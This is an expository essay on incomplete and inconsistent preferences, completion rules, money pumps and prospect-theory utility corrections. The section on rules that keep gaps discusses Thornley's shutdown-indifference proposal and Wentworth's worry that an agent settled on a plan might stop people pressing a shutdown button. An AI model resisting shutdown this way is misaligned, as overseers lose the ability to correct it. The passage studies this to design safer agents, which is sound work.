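Suppose someone isn't sure how much large sums of money matter to her compared with small ones. Two utility functions, u and v, both seem right, and she ranks one gamble above another only if both functions support it. Each runs in straight lines between these values:

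| | $0 | $20 | $40 | $60 | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 100 |
| v | 0 | 40 | 55 | 70 | 100 |

She considers three gambles, two of which happen to have a certain outcome:

| Gamble | Expected utility under u | Expected utility under v |
|---|---|---|
| S: $60 for certain | 90 | 70 |
| G: a 75% chance of $100, otherwise nothing | 75 | 75 |
| T: $40 for certain | 60 | 55 |

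Both functions rank S and G above T, but they rank S and G in opposite orders, so her preferences have one gap. She isn't indifferent between S and G, because adding a dollar to S wouldn't make her prefer it to G. G is worth a certain $50 under u and a certain $67 or so under v. Any certain amount between the two is unranked against G.

Adding a third function that averages u and v would change none of her preferences, because the average agrees with u and v whenever they agree with each other. The theorem therefore doesn't determine whether the average belongs in the set. It also doesn't give the functions weights, which a completion may need.

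Some philosophers would object even to the preferences that all the functions support. Suppose a person can't rank an apple against an orange, even if one of them comes with five cents. A coin toss decides which fruit goes into the left box and which into the right, and someone then adds five cents to the left box. Every function that values money gives the left box a higher expected utility. Yet however the coin lands, she won't prefer what's in the left box to what's in the right. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) argues that she should still prefer the left box, because it offers the same chance of each fruit, with five cents added.

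### Utility functions without gambles

Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, constructs a set of utility functions for people who have said nothing about gambles. The construction treats each preference for x over y as a favorable trade, written [x] − [y], and adds these trades together. A utility function is admissible if it gives no favorable trade a negative value. With finitely many options, the admissible functions all agree that x ranks at least as high as y exactly when the person ranks them that way, either directly or through a chain of other options.

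In the earlier example, someone preferred a to b and a to c and had never compared d with anything. Any utility function that ranks a at least as high as b and c is admissible, whatever value it assigns to d. Each new preference adds a linear inequality and narrows the set of admissible functions. Aryal suggests measuring the remaining ambiguity by the angle these functions span, although this angle depends on the choice of coordinates.

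The paper's abstract also mentions intransitive preferences, but the construction removes cycles instead of representing them. If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the three favorable trades add up to zero. No admissible function can give any of these trades a positive value, so all three options get the same utility. The strengths of 7, 5 and 3 in the running example would make no difference. *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2019) gives a form of expected utility representation for any preferences between gambles that satisfy independence, even if those preferences are neither complete nor transitive.

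### Completing by a weighted average

The simplest way to fill the gap between S and G is to average the two functions. With equal weights, S scores 80 and G scores 75, so S is better. With weight w on u and 1 − w on v, S scores 70 + 20w, which beats G's 75 only if w is more than 1/4.

A weighted average is a utility function, so this completion satisfies independence. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, any completion that satisfies independence and continuity can be represented by a single utility function. If that function keeps all the rankings on which u and v agree, it must be a weighted sum of the two, apart from its zero and unit. An analyst who requires both conditions therefore has to put u and v on a common scale and choose a weight, and in this case the ranking of S and G depends only on the weight.

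### Completing by caution

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues propose a rule that needs no weights. It values each gamble at its lowest certainty equivalent across the utility functions in the set. A gamble's certainty equivalent under a utility function is the certain amount of money that has the same expected utility as the gamble. G is worth $50 under u and about $67 under v, so its value is $50. S is worth $60 under both, so she takes S.

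They derive the rule from the cautious principle that a person takes a certain amount of money over a gamble unless she already ranks the gamble at least as high. They prove that exactly one complete and transitive ordering follows this principle, keeps her existing rankings, prefers more money to less and gives every gamble a certainty equivalent. This ordering can turn a strict preference into a tie, so it is a completion in a slightly looser sense than before. Changing the scale of u or v has no effect, because the rule compares amounts of money. The caution itself is arbitrary, since a bold person could use the highest certainty equivalent instead, value G at $67 and choose it.

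The cautious rule violates independence. Suppose both options now depend on a draw that gives her only a one-in-five chance of getting them, and nothing otherwise:

| | Certainty equivalent under u | Under v | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| S becomes a 20% chance of $60 | $12 | $7 | $7 |
| G becomes a 15% chance of $100 | $10 | $7.50 | $7.50 |

She now prefers the chance of $100. The reversal happens because u gives the lowest value when large sums are likely, and v gives it when they are not. If the same function always gave the lowest value, only that function would matter and the rule would satisfy independence.

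Violations can only go in this direction. If she ranks a gamble at least as high as a certain amount, the cautious rule never reverses that ranking when both are mixed with the same thing. Many people show the permitted pattern. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky with 95 participants, more than half chose a certain 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000, but a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000. In *Caution and Reference Effects* (2022), Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva also use caution to explain loss aversion and the endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more once they own it.

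This makes it hard to tell from choices whether a person has gaps. Someone who fills her gaps cautiously chooses exactly like someone who has complete preferences and a taste for certainty. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues can still pick out the comparisons in a complete ranking that stay the same when both options are mixed with any third gamble. They interpret these as the comparisons she is confident about, though her choices don't confirm that interpretation. Her choice of S over G isn't one of these comparisons, since it reversed when the chances shrank.

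Data on many people can sometimes be used to test whether they all have complete preferences. In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025) give each option an upper and a lower utility, which allows two options to be incomparable. They show that an instrumental variable, roughly an outside factor unrelated to tastes, can make it possible to reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete. They apply their methods to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

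### Completing by the worst case

Comparing the lowest expected utilities gives the opposite answer, though it may seem equally cautious. The lowest figure is 70 for S and 75 for G, so G wins. But this result depends on the scales. Adding 10 to every value of v changes none of her preferences, yet it raises the lowest figure for S to 80 and leaves the one for G at 75, so S would then win.

The comparison makes more sense when a person knows her tastes and is unsure only about probabilities, because she then has a single utility scale. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, study this situation. The same numbers can illustrate it. Suppose one expert puts the chance of rain at 80% and another at 40%, and the options have these utilities:

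| Option | If it rains | If it stays dry | Expected, 80% rain | Expected, 40% rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 100 | 50 | 90 | 70 |
| G | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| T | 62.5 | 50 | 60 | 55 |

Gilboa and colleagues give the person two preference relations. The incomplete one contains her firm judgements, which she could convince other people to accept. In it, she ranks one option at least as high as another only if it does at least as well under every probability she takes seriously, here 40% to 80%. The complete one describes what she will choose, and requires only that nobody can convince her she is wrong.

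Two conditions connect the relations. First, her choices must respect her firm judgements. Second, she must rank an option whose value doesn't depend on the weather at least as high as an uncertain one, unless she firmly judges the uncertain one to be at least as good. Given the relations' other axioms, these conditions hold exactly when she ranks options by their lowest expected utility, so she chooses G.

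This completion violates independence because mixing options can remove uncertainty. Take another option, H, with a utility of 50 if it rains and 100 if it stays dry. A fair coin toss between S and H has an expected utility of 75 in either weather. A toss between G and H has an expected utility of 62.5 if it rains and 87.5 if it stays dry, so its worst-case expected utility is 67.5. She therefore prefers the toss between S and H to the toss between G and H, even though she prefers G to S.

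Gilboa and colleagues don't consider this a mistake. If she can prove that one option is better than another, the usual argument for independence extends the proof to mixtures, so her firm judgements should satisfy the axiom. But she has no such proof if she chose G only because she had to choose something. They still require independence for mixtures with options whose value doesn't depend on the weather, since such options can't hedge against it.

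They concede that looking only at the worst case is extreme. To complete her preferences, a person could use a narrower range of probabilities than the one behind her firm judgements. If she also wants full independence, she has to pick a single probability from that range. Here she would prefer S if she picks a chance of rain above 50%, and G if she picks one below.

The rules give these results for the three options:

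| Rule | S | G | T | Choice | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, weight 0.5 on u | 80 | 75 | 57.5 | S | Satisfied |
| Average, weight 0.1 on u | 72 | 75 | 55.5 | G | Satisfied |
| Lowest certainty equivalent | $60 | $50 | $40 | S | Violated |
| Lowest expected utility, with unknown chance of rain | 70 | 75 | 55 | G | Violated |

T always comes last because the person was already sure of that. A person can also be unsure which rule to use. In *From Preferences to Choice*, Girlanda (2014) models someone who considers several criteria for completing her preferences, and shows that the final ordering depends on her attitude toward those criteria. She can also be unsure about both her tastes and the probabilities. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau represents such preferences by a set of pairs, each made up of probabilities and utilities.

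### The money pump for gaps

Since the choice of completion is partly arbitrary, a person might prefer to leave the gap alone. The best-known argument against this is a money pump that Ruth Chang suggested in 1997 and Gustafsson later discussed. In the version where u and v disagree about money, it works like this:

1. She has a certain $60. A dealer offers her G in exchange. She hasn't ranked the two, so she may accept.
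2. The dealer offers her a certain $55 for G. She hasn't ranked these two either, so she may accept again.

She has lost $5, and she knew both offers in advance. The dealer could bring her down almost to $50 by repeating the trick with smaller amounts.

In the money pump for cyclic preferences, the person strictly preferred each trade she was offered. Here she could refuse either trade without going against any preference. So the argument needs a further premise, that she will treat the choice between G and $55 as open even though she has just given up $60. Gustafsson supports this premise with the principle that a rational preference between two options can't depend on past events.

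The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the premise. He proposes that people with gaps in their preferences never choose an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. If she has given up $60, she may keep G but may not take $55.

Thornley argues that the policy never forces her to act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own later choices. Suppose she turned down A and now faces B and C. She would have turned down A only if at least one of them was not worse than A. If B is worse than A, the policy requires her to take C. This would go against her preferences only if she preferred B to C, but then C would also be worse than A, and she would not have turned down A.

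The policy does make her behavior depend on the past. It allows someone who starts with G to exchange it for $55, but not someone who gave up $60 for G. Thornley is mainly concerned with designing AI agents. For that purpose, he thinks it matters only whether an agent can make a plan and stick to it, not whether philosophers would call the agent rational.

### Committing to a completion

A person could also avoid the pump by refusing every trade between unranked options, but she might then miss out on gains. This is the basis of the argument in Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They imagine two people, John and David, who share a pizza and change the topping only if both of them prefer the new one. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

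| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have no ranking between anchovy and either one. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. They could do better with a contract in which each gives up his veto. They would then have a complete ordering, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third.

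To see why the contract may need an element of chance, suppose that on 20 evenings they have mushroom and can switch to anchovy, and on 40 evenings they have anchovy and can switch to pepperoni:

| Policy | Final toppings | David's total | John's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20 mushroom, 40 anchovy | 140 | 80 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 20 anchovy, 40 pepperoni | 140 | 140 |
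| John gives up his, David gives up his half the time | 40 anchovy, 20 pepperoni | 160 | 100 |

David has no reason to sign the second policy, but both gain from the third, which replaces 20 mushroom pizzas with pepperoni and leaves the number of anchovy pizzas unchanged.

Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any agent that prefers B to A and has a third option, C, unranked against both. They argue that the agent can always fill the gaps at random, with probabilities chosen so that it gets C as often as before, B more often and A less often. If no such trio exists, options with a gap between them can share a utility, so a utility function already fits. They conclude that agents with gaps have an incentive to commit to a completion.

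Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch and list several weak points. David and John must agree about which offers are likely. They must also look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, because if they looked ahead when trading, they might accept a worse pizza in order to exchange it later. Wentworth and Lorell hope to remove this last assumption by replacing the utility of each pizza with its value for future trades, which can change over time.

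The argument also assumes that an agent without a contract refuses every trade between options it has not ranked, whereas the money pump requires the agent to accept such trades. An agent that plans ahead need not follow either policy.

### Rules that keep the gaps

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) gives a decision rule for an agent with gaps in its preferences. At each point, the agent picks a plan that its preferences make acceptable and that wasn't strictly worse than another such plan available earlier. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as they meet Suzumura's condition that no cycle contains a strict preference.

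The proof covers uncertain events and agents that look ahead in different ways. Some re-plan at every step, while others work backward from what they expect to do later. Petersen shows that, for the second kind, the usual rule for incomplete preferences isn't enough without the comparison with earlier plans.

In the pizza example, the rule excludes keeping both vetoes if the pair know how often each offer will come, because the third policy scores higher on both utility functions. But they can adopt that policy as a plan for those 60 evenings without ranking anchovy against the other toppings in general. The gain requires them to make a plan and keep to it, but not to have a complete ordering.

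The dispute matters for Thornley's AI safety proposal, which is to train agents to have no preference between futures in which people shut them down at different times, so that they won't give anything up to prevent or hasten a shutdown. If agents tend to complete their preferences, as Wentworth and Lorell argue, this protection could disappear.

Petersen accepts that his rule may close some gaps when unforeseen options appear. An agent that gave up $60 for G, and only then learns that it can exchange G for $55, must refuse the exchange, as if it preferred G to the $55. He proves a limit on this effect for options that fall into separate classes, where any two options in the same class are comparable and no two from different classes are. The agent can always choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes.

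Thornley's futures can form such classes, one for each shutdown time, but gambles for money usually don't. In the worked case, a certain $70 is comparable with both $60 and G, although $60 and G aren't comparable with each other, so the limit doesn't apply.

In a comment on Petersen's article, Wentworth objects that the agent fills its gaps at the start. Many plans may be acceptable at that point, but once the agent has picked one, it behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replies that an agent that picked G over $60 might pick $60 if it faced the same choice again, so its behavior on one occasion doesn't reveal a complete ordering.

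Wentworth's objection depends on treating preferences as whatever explains the agent's behavior after it has chosen a plan, while Petersen's reply depends on also counting what the agent would have been willing to choose. Wentworth considers the later behavior decisive for shutdown, because an agent that has settled on a plan in which nobody presses the button might stop people from pressing it. Petersen agrees that a free choice between plans isn't enough to prevent this, and relies on the further conditions in Thornley's proposal.

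## Correcting utilities for known distortions in how people judge risk

Someone who ranks every pair of gambles can still break the independence axiom, as in the choices that Maurice Allais described. In the version that the statistician Leonard Savage discussed in 1954, she chooses between Gambles 1 and 2 and, separately, between Gambles 3 and 4. A draw from 100 lottery tickets determines what each gamble pays:

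| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden note in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) that many people prefer Gamble 1 (a certain $500,000) to Gamble 2 (a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing), but prefer Gamble 4 (a 10% chance of $2,500,000) to Gamble 3 (an 11% chance of $500,000). These preferences conflict with expected utility. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, $2,500,000 a utility of 1 and $500,000 a utility of u. The first preference means that u > 0.10 + 0.89u, so 0.11u > 0.10. The second means that 0.10 > 0.11u, so no value of u fits both.

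In each choice, both gambles pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so independence requires her to ignore those tickets. On tickets 1 to 11, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 is identical to Gamble 4. She must therefore prefer Gambles 1 and 3 if u is above 10/11 (about 0.91), and Gambles 2 and 4 if it is below.

Savage himself first preferred Gambles 1 and 4. After laying out the tickets like this, he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and concluded that he had corrected an error. Someone else could look at the same tickets and switch from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, which would satisfy the axiom just as well.

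### Two ways to ask for the same utility

Analysts usually measure the utility of an outcome by asking people to compare it with a gamble. In the probability equivalence method, which medical researchers call the standard gamble, the analyst fixes the outcome and asks what probability of winning would make the gamble equally good. Suppose a woman says that $300 for certain is as good as a 70% chance of $1,000 and a 30% chance of nothing. If u($0) = 0 and u($1,000) = 1, then u($300) = 0.70.

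In the certainty equivalence method, the analyst fixes the gamble and asks what sure amount would be equally good. Suppose the same woman says that a 50% chance of $1,000 is as good as $300, which gives u($300) = 0.50. If she could exchange $300 for a 60% chance of $1,000, an adviser using the earlier figure would tell her to refuse, while one using 0.50 would tell her to accept.

Under expected utility, the certainty equivalence and probability equivalence methods should agree, apart from random error. But in 1985 John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker showed that probability equivalence gives systematically higher utilities. A year later, Mark McCord and Richard de Neufville found that certainty equivalence produces different utility functions depending on the probability in the gamble.

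### Removing the distortions

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, propose correcting people's answers to the questions used to measure utility. They use prospect theory to describe how people answer and expected utility to advise them. The method is for cases in which nobody can go through the inconsistencies with the person. Infante and colleagues illustrate it with a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's answers to an earlier survey.

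In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. They give losses more weight than gains of the same size, and they replace each probability p with a decision weight w(p). In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman proposed the formula

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

They estimated γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, which means people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. They also estimated that people weigh a loss 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain. L denotes this ratio, and w+ and w− denote the weights on gains and losses.

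The correction for probability equivalence assumes that people take the certain outcome as their reference point. If its utility is U, winning the gamble is a gain of 1 − U and losing it is a loss of U. The person is indifferent when the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

w+(p)·(1 − U) = L·w−(1 − p)·U.

Solving for U gives the corrected utility:

U = w+(p) / (w+(p) + L·w−(1 − p)).

Without distortions, L is 1 and the weights equal the probabilities, so U equals p. With the 1992 estimates and p = 0.90, w+(0.90) is about 0.71 and w−(0.10) about 0.17. The corrected utility is 0.71 / (0.71 + 2.25 × 0.17), or 0.65. Correcting only for loss aversion would give 0.80, and correcting only for probability weighting would give 0.81.

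Correcting a utility can change a doctor's advice. Suppose a patient's survey answers imply a utility of 0.90 for life with a chronic illness, where full health counts as 1 and death as 0, and the correction lowers it to 0.65. An operation offers an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death, so its expected utility is 0.80. A doctor who used 0.90 would advise against the operation, while one who used 0.65 would recommend it.

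In certainty equivalence questions, people seem to treat the worst outcome as the reference point. Everything is then a gain, and the corrected utility is simply w+(p). The two corrections give these results:

| Probability at which the person is indifferent | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected utility, probability equivalence | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Corrected utility, certainty equivalence | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

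The woman's two answers about $300 are therefore compatible. Her 70% in the first method and 50% in the second both give a corrected utility of 0.42.

This agreement depends on the reference points, which prospect theory does not specify. If she instead took the $1,000 as her reference point in the second question, she would see every other outcome as a loss, and the corrected utility would be 1 − w−(1 − p), or 0.55.

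### The experiment and the tradeoff method

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker tested the correction by asking 51 people questions about years of life, and analysed the answers of 48. Each participant answered five questions of each type. Under expected utility, the two methods gave different utilities, and the correction removed the discrepancies. The correction's parameters came from Tversky and Kahneman's earlier study of other people, so the analysts had not chosen them to produce this agreement.

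However, two methods can agree on a wrong number. The participants also answered questions from the tradeoff method, which Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe published in 1996. Its design prevents probability weighting from affecting the result, so it doesn't require an estimate of the weights.

Suppose a coin toss pays nothing on heads and $1,200 on tails. The analyst asks how much a second toss, which pays only $1,000 on tails, must pay on heads to be as good. If the answer is $100, the analyst starts again with a toss that pays $100 on heads and $1,200 on tails, and asks what payment on heads would make up for getting only $1,000 on tails. Suppose the answer is $230. The increases from $0 to $100 and from $100 to $230 each compensate for losing the same $200 on tails, so they must add the same utility.

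Whatever weights she puts on heads and tails, they are the same in both questions and cancel out. This works only if the heads prize is always smaller than the tails prize and she treats every prize as a gain.

One participant's answers formed the sequence 0, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21 and 28 years. Each step adds the same amount of utility, so the end of the third step, 10 years, has a utility of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across all 48 participants, the median probability equivalent for the third step was 0.70, which the correction lowers to 0.42. The correction brought the median closer to the tradeoff value of 0.5 but overshot it.

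Each question in the tradeoff method starts from the previous answer, so an early mistake affects every later step. The method also requires people to make unfamiliar exchanges, and two of the 51 participants refused to make any.

### Tests with other methods

Later tests gave the correction less support. Oliver (2003), in *The internal consistency of the standard gamble*, checked whether it makes different versions of the standard gamble agree, such as comparing a health state directly with full health and death or going through an intermediate state. Only one of the five adjustments Oliver tried improved on plain expected utility, and it removed loss aversion without changing the probabilities.

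In *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005) compared five methods in an experiment with 65 economics students in Murcia. The students valued two states of poor health, each lasting 13, 24 or 38 years. They used one method per session, with at least a week between sessions so they would be unlikely to remember their earlier answers.

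Three of the methods compared a certain outcome with a gamble. The other two compared two gambles, an approach that McCord and de Neufville had proposed to avoid the special attraction of certainty. In one of these, the lottery equivalent method, a student considered a 35% chance of living in poor health, with death otherwise. The analysts then looked for the probability r of full health, again with death otherwise, that the student found equally good. Under expected utility, the utility of the poor health state is r/0.35.

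For 38 years in the milder state, the median answers were:

| Method | Median answer | Utility under expected utility | Corrected with the 1992 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability equivalence | 72% | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Lottery equivalent | 17% | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Probability equivalence gives a higher utility than the lottery equivalent before the correction but a lower one afterwards, and the gap is slightly larger. The corrected lottery equivalent assumes that the students took death as their reference point. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues suggest that the students overweighted small probabilities less than the 1992 parameters imply, and that the standard correction therefore inflated the lottery equivalents.

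The researchers made 60 comparisons between pairs of methods across both health states and all three durations. Under expected utility with a constant value for each year of life, 44 of the pairs differed significantly. Under prospect theory, 33 did with the 1992 parameters and 15 with parameters fitted to the students' answers. The fitted version had the best result of any theory they tried, but they chose its parameters to make the methods agree. With four parameters to adjust and only five methods to reconcile, some of the improvement comes from the fitting.

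The choice of parameters also matters for individual utilities. With the median values fitted for 13 years in the milder state, a stated probability of 0.90 would become 0.74 instead of 0.65.

In the main analysis, the two methods that compare gambles with gambles did not differ significantly under plain expected utility. This fits earlier evidence that people mostly violate expected utility when one option is certain. An analyst could therefore use only risky options and skip the correction. But the agreement depended on assuming that each year of life has the same value. When the analysts instead fitted a curve to the value of life years, the two methods differed significantly.

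None of the theories explained all the answers. People may pay more attention to whatever the question asks them to adjust. The correction ignores this tendency, called scale compatibility. Bleichrodt and Pinto found evidence of both scale compatibility and loss aversion in medical decisions. The size of each effect varied with the tradeoff, and most participants did not consistently follow either pattern. This is a problem for a correction that uses a single value of L.

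Researchers also disagree about prospect theory itself. Harrison and Swarthout found in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* that the theory's 1992 version explained their data poorly. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023) argue in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* that loss aversion persists when little is at stake, contrary to other researchers' claims, and that the usual way of measuring it can confuse it with other effects.

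### Whether a true preference lies underneath

Even a perfect description of someone's answers would not show which parts are mistakes. Infante and colleagues argue that correcting utilities for distortions is a form of preference purification, in which an analyst tries to reconstruct what a person would have preferred without errors of reasoning. They say this assumes that each person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences.

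They question whether such an agent exists. In one experiment, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already owned one wanted $7.12 for it. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show that either price is mistaken.

To test the idea, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has unlimited intelligence, information and self-control but the same feelings as an ordinary man, Joe. Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner knows everything about how each would affect his health and pleasure, but this may not determine which is better overall. If it doesn't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by also taking the more prominent one. To choose consistently, he would have to invent a preference that Joe never had.

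Suppose someone facing the Allais choices treats all the prizes as gains and weights probabilities according to the 1992 estimates. Prospect theory then predicts that she will choose Gambles 1 and 4 if her utility for $500,000 is between about 0.68 and 0.95. An adviser who used the correction would tell her to switch from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 if that utility is below 0.91, and from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 if it is above. Over most of the range, this advice is the opposite of Savage's revision. Savage reached his by reflection, and neither he nor the adviser can point to a mistake in reasoning that shows which choice was wrong.

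The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who had defended a form of purification, disputed these criticisms. He regards a preference as a judgment about which option is better, all things considered, and judgments can be mistaken. Infante and colleagues replied in *On the Econ within* (2016), acknowledging that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. Their objection still applies where good reasoning leaves two options unranked, which Hausman accepts can happen.

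*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purifying preferences without assuming that people have an inner agent whose preferences are already coherent. It separates procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. An analyst can then ask what her preferences would be if they were coherent. But the Allais preferences can be made coherent in two ways, and coherence alone doesn't determine which to choose.

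### Correcting more than necessary

Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, accepts for the sake of argument that expected utility is the right standard and that prospect theory describes people well, but objects that the correction imposes one attitude to risk on everyone. Her example is the Cookie Monster, who values every cookie equally but prefers 47 cookies to a coin toss between 100 cookies and none. He may satisfy all four axioms, with a utility function that reflects his caution as well as his love of cookies, and nobody has shown that he should want to maximise the average number of cookies instead.

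Now suppose he weights probabilities according to the 1992 estimates. A 50% chance of 100 cookies is worth 42 cookies to him, and a 90% chance is worth 71. The correction treats the whole effect as an error and raises these values to 50 and 90. But a utility function with u(42) = 0.5 and u(71) = 0.9 fits both answers without any correction. Offered 45 cookies or a coin toss for 100, he will take the 45. An adviser who used the correction would recommend the toss, even though taking the 45 maximizes expected utility under that utility function.

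Thoma therefore prefers to find the expected utility function that fits a person's choices most closely. This is a form of minimal repair, so the result depends on how the analyst measures closeness and which gambles the person has considered.

Thoma also doubts that the correction isolates what people value. Some may care about the gamble itself, such as its thrill or the chance of avoiding any loss, and others may really mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker count a real dislike of losses as part of a person's utility, and want to remove only the loss aversion that changes with irrelevant details of how someone describes the decision. She replies that the two are hard to separate using choices alone.

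Some evidence suggests that the corrected utilities measure more than a tendency to choose one gamble over another. In 2007 Mohammed Abdellaoui, Carolina Barrios and Peter Wakker compared utilities derived from prospect theory with people's direct judgments of how strongly they preferred one amount of money to another, and found that the two agreed well. Thoma points out that the study used only simple gambles with two possible gains. Even if the result holds generally, it supports using the corrected utilities to measure how much people value outcomes, but doesn't show that people should ignore risk when pursuing what they value.

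### Gambles without a known distortion

The correction works only if a model of the distortion fits the person's answers. In niplav's example, every gamble yields either α or β, and someone prefers a 75% chance of α to a 25% chance but prefers a 30% chance to a 70% chance. In prospect theory, raising the probability of the better outcome always makes a gamble better. No choice of probability weights and loss aversion can therefore produce both preferences, so the analyst can't use the theory to correct the answers.

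niplav looked for a more general repair and tried two ways of representing inconsistent preferences between gambles. One used a graph with weights, which HodgeRank can repair, and the other allowed any set of comparisons at all. niplav found neither satisfactory and has no repair method for the second.

An analyst with a finite record of comparisons could look for the utilities that contradict the fewest of them. In the Allais case this produces a tie, because reversing either choice restores consistency. Suppose the analyst repeats the first choice with a top prize of $2,501,000, and the person again takes the certain $500,000. Keeping Gamble 4 would now mean overruling two answers instead of one, so the method would reverse the choice of Gamble 4, as Savage did. If the analyst had instead repeated the second choice with a top prize of $2,499,000, and the person had again taken the chance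 of the larger prize, the method would have reversed the first choice, as people who switch to Gamble 2 do.

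## Settling conflicts by the person's own higher-order preferences

In the procedures described so far, the analyst chooses the rule that decides which preferences to change. But people also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences or about how to settle conflicts among them. A smoker may wish she didn't want cigarettes, and someone who notices a cycle in her choices may care more about being consistent than about any one of those choices. If the analyst could use meta-preferences to choose the rule, the result would depend more on the person and less on the analyst.

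Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the proof that behavior alone can't reveal what someone wants, published the most detailed plan for settling conflicts this way in 2019. His research agenda aims to combine one person's preferences and meta-preferences at a given time into a single utility function for an AI system to act on. He chose a utility function because he expects it to stay stable when people or machines become able to modify themselves, and because it is easy to transfer from one agent to another.

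### From mental models to a utility function

Armstrong starts from partial preferences, each of which compares two situations, such as being rich and being poor, that differ in one respect within a person's mental model of the world. Each partial preference has a weight that measures how strongly she feels. Mental models are part of how her brain works, so they contain information that her choices lack. Armstrong acknowledges that treating them as her preferences is still an assumption.

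At any moment a person is thinking about very few comparisons, so the analyst has to ask hypothetical questions to find the rest. Armstrong allows only questions that need little explanation, because a long build-up could create the preference it was meant to reveal. He would also reduce the weight of answers about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, even if the person feels certain. The synthesis then has four steps:

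1. Group similar partial preferences and extend each group to all possible worlds. A fear of being mugged in an alley might become an aversion to violence and theft anywhere.
2. Put the extended preferences on a common scale and add them up according to their weights.
3. Use meta-preferences to raise or lower those weights, and add again.
4. Use meta-preferences about the synthesis itself, such as a wish to give simple principles extra weight, to change how the other steps work.

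The process should also remove the effects of false beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person because he thinks it would make him happy and respected, the synthesis keeps his wish for happiness and respect. It drops the wish for the relationship if the relationship would bring neither.

The first step is difficult. A commenter on the agenda said that he valued happy conscious experiences but couldn't tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one, so he didn't see how standard machine learning would extend his preference to all possible worlds. Armstrong agreed that machine learning couldn't yet do this. He thought the difficulty belonged to an earlier stage, working out what a person's concepts refer to, but this doesn't solve it.

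### Weighted comparisons and a sorting robot

Armstrong originally gave half a point to the preferred option in each comparison and took half a point from the other. *Toy model piece 5: combining partial preferences* explains why he abandoned this method. Suppose someone prefers A to B and C, and B to C, D and E, all with weight 1. A has two wins, while B has three wins and a loss, so both score 1, even though she prefers A to B. If she also preferred B to a sixth option, B would overtake A.

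He now chooses the utilities U that minimise

Σ wᵢ · (wᵢ − [U(better) − U(worse)])²,

where the sum runs over her comparisons and wᵢ is the weight of each. This is the HodgeRank formula with the strength of each preference also serving as its weight. Armstrong's reason is that people who only slightly prefer one option usually don't much mind if the order comes out wrong. In the running example, with strengths of 7, 5 and 3, A comes out 3.8 above B and B 0.6 above C, whereas equal weights left B and C tied.

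*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the method to an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes ("rubes") and blue eggs ("bleggs") from a conveyor belt into bins. Its preferences have these average weights:

| Preference | Rubes | Bleggs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct bin over wrong bin | 20 | 17 |
| Correct bin over floor | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over wrong bin | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over conveyor belt | 2 | 0 |
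| Any place on the belt over the next one along | 1 | 1 |

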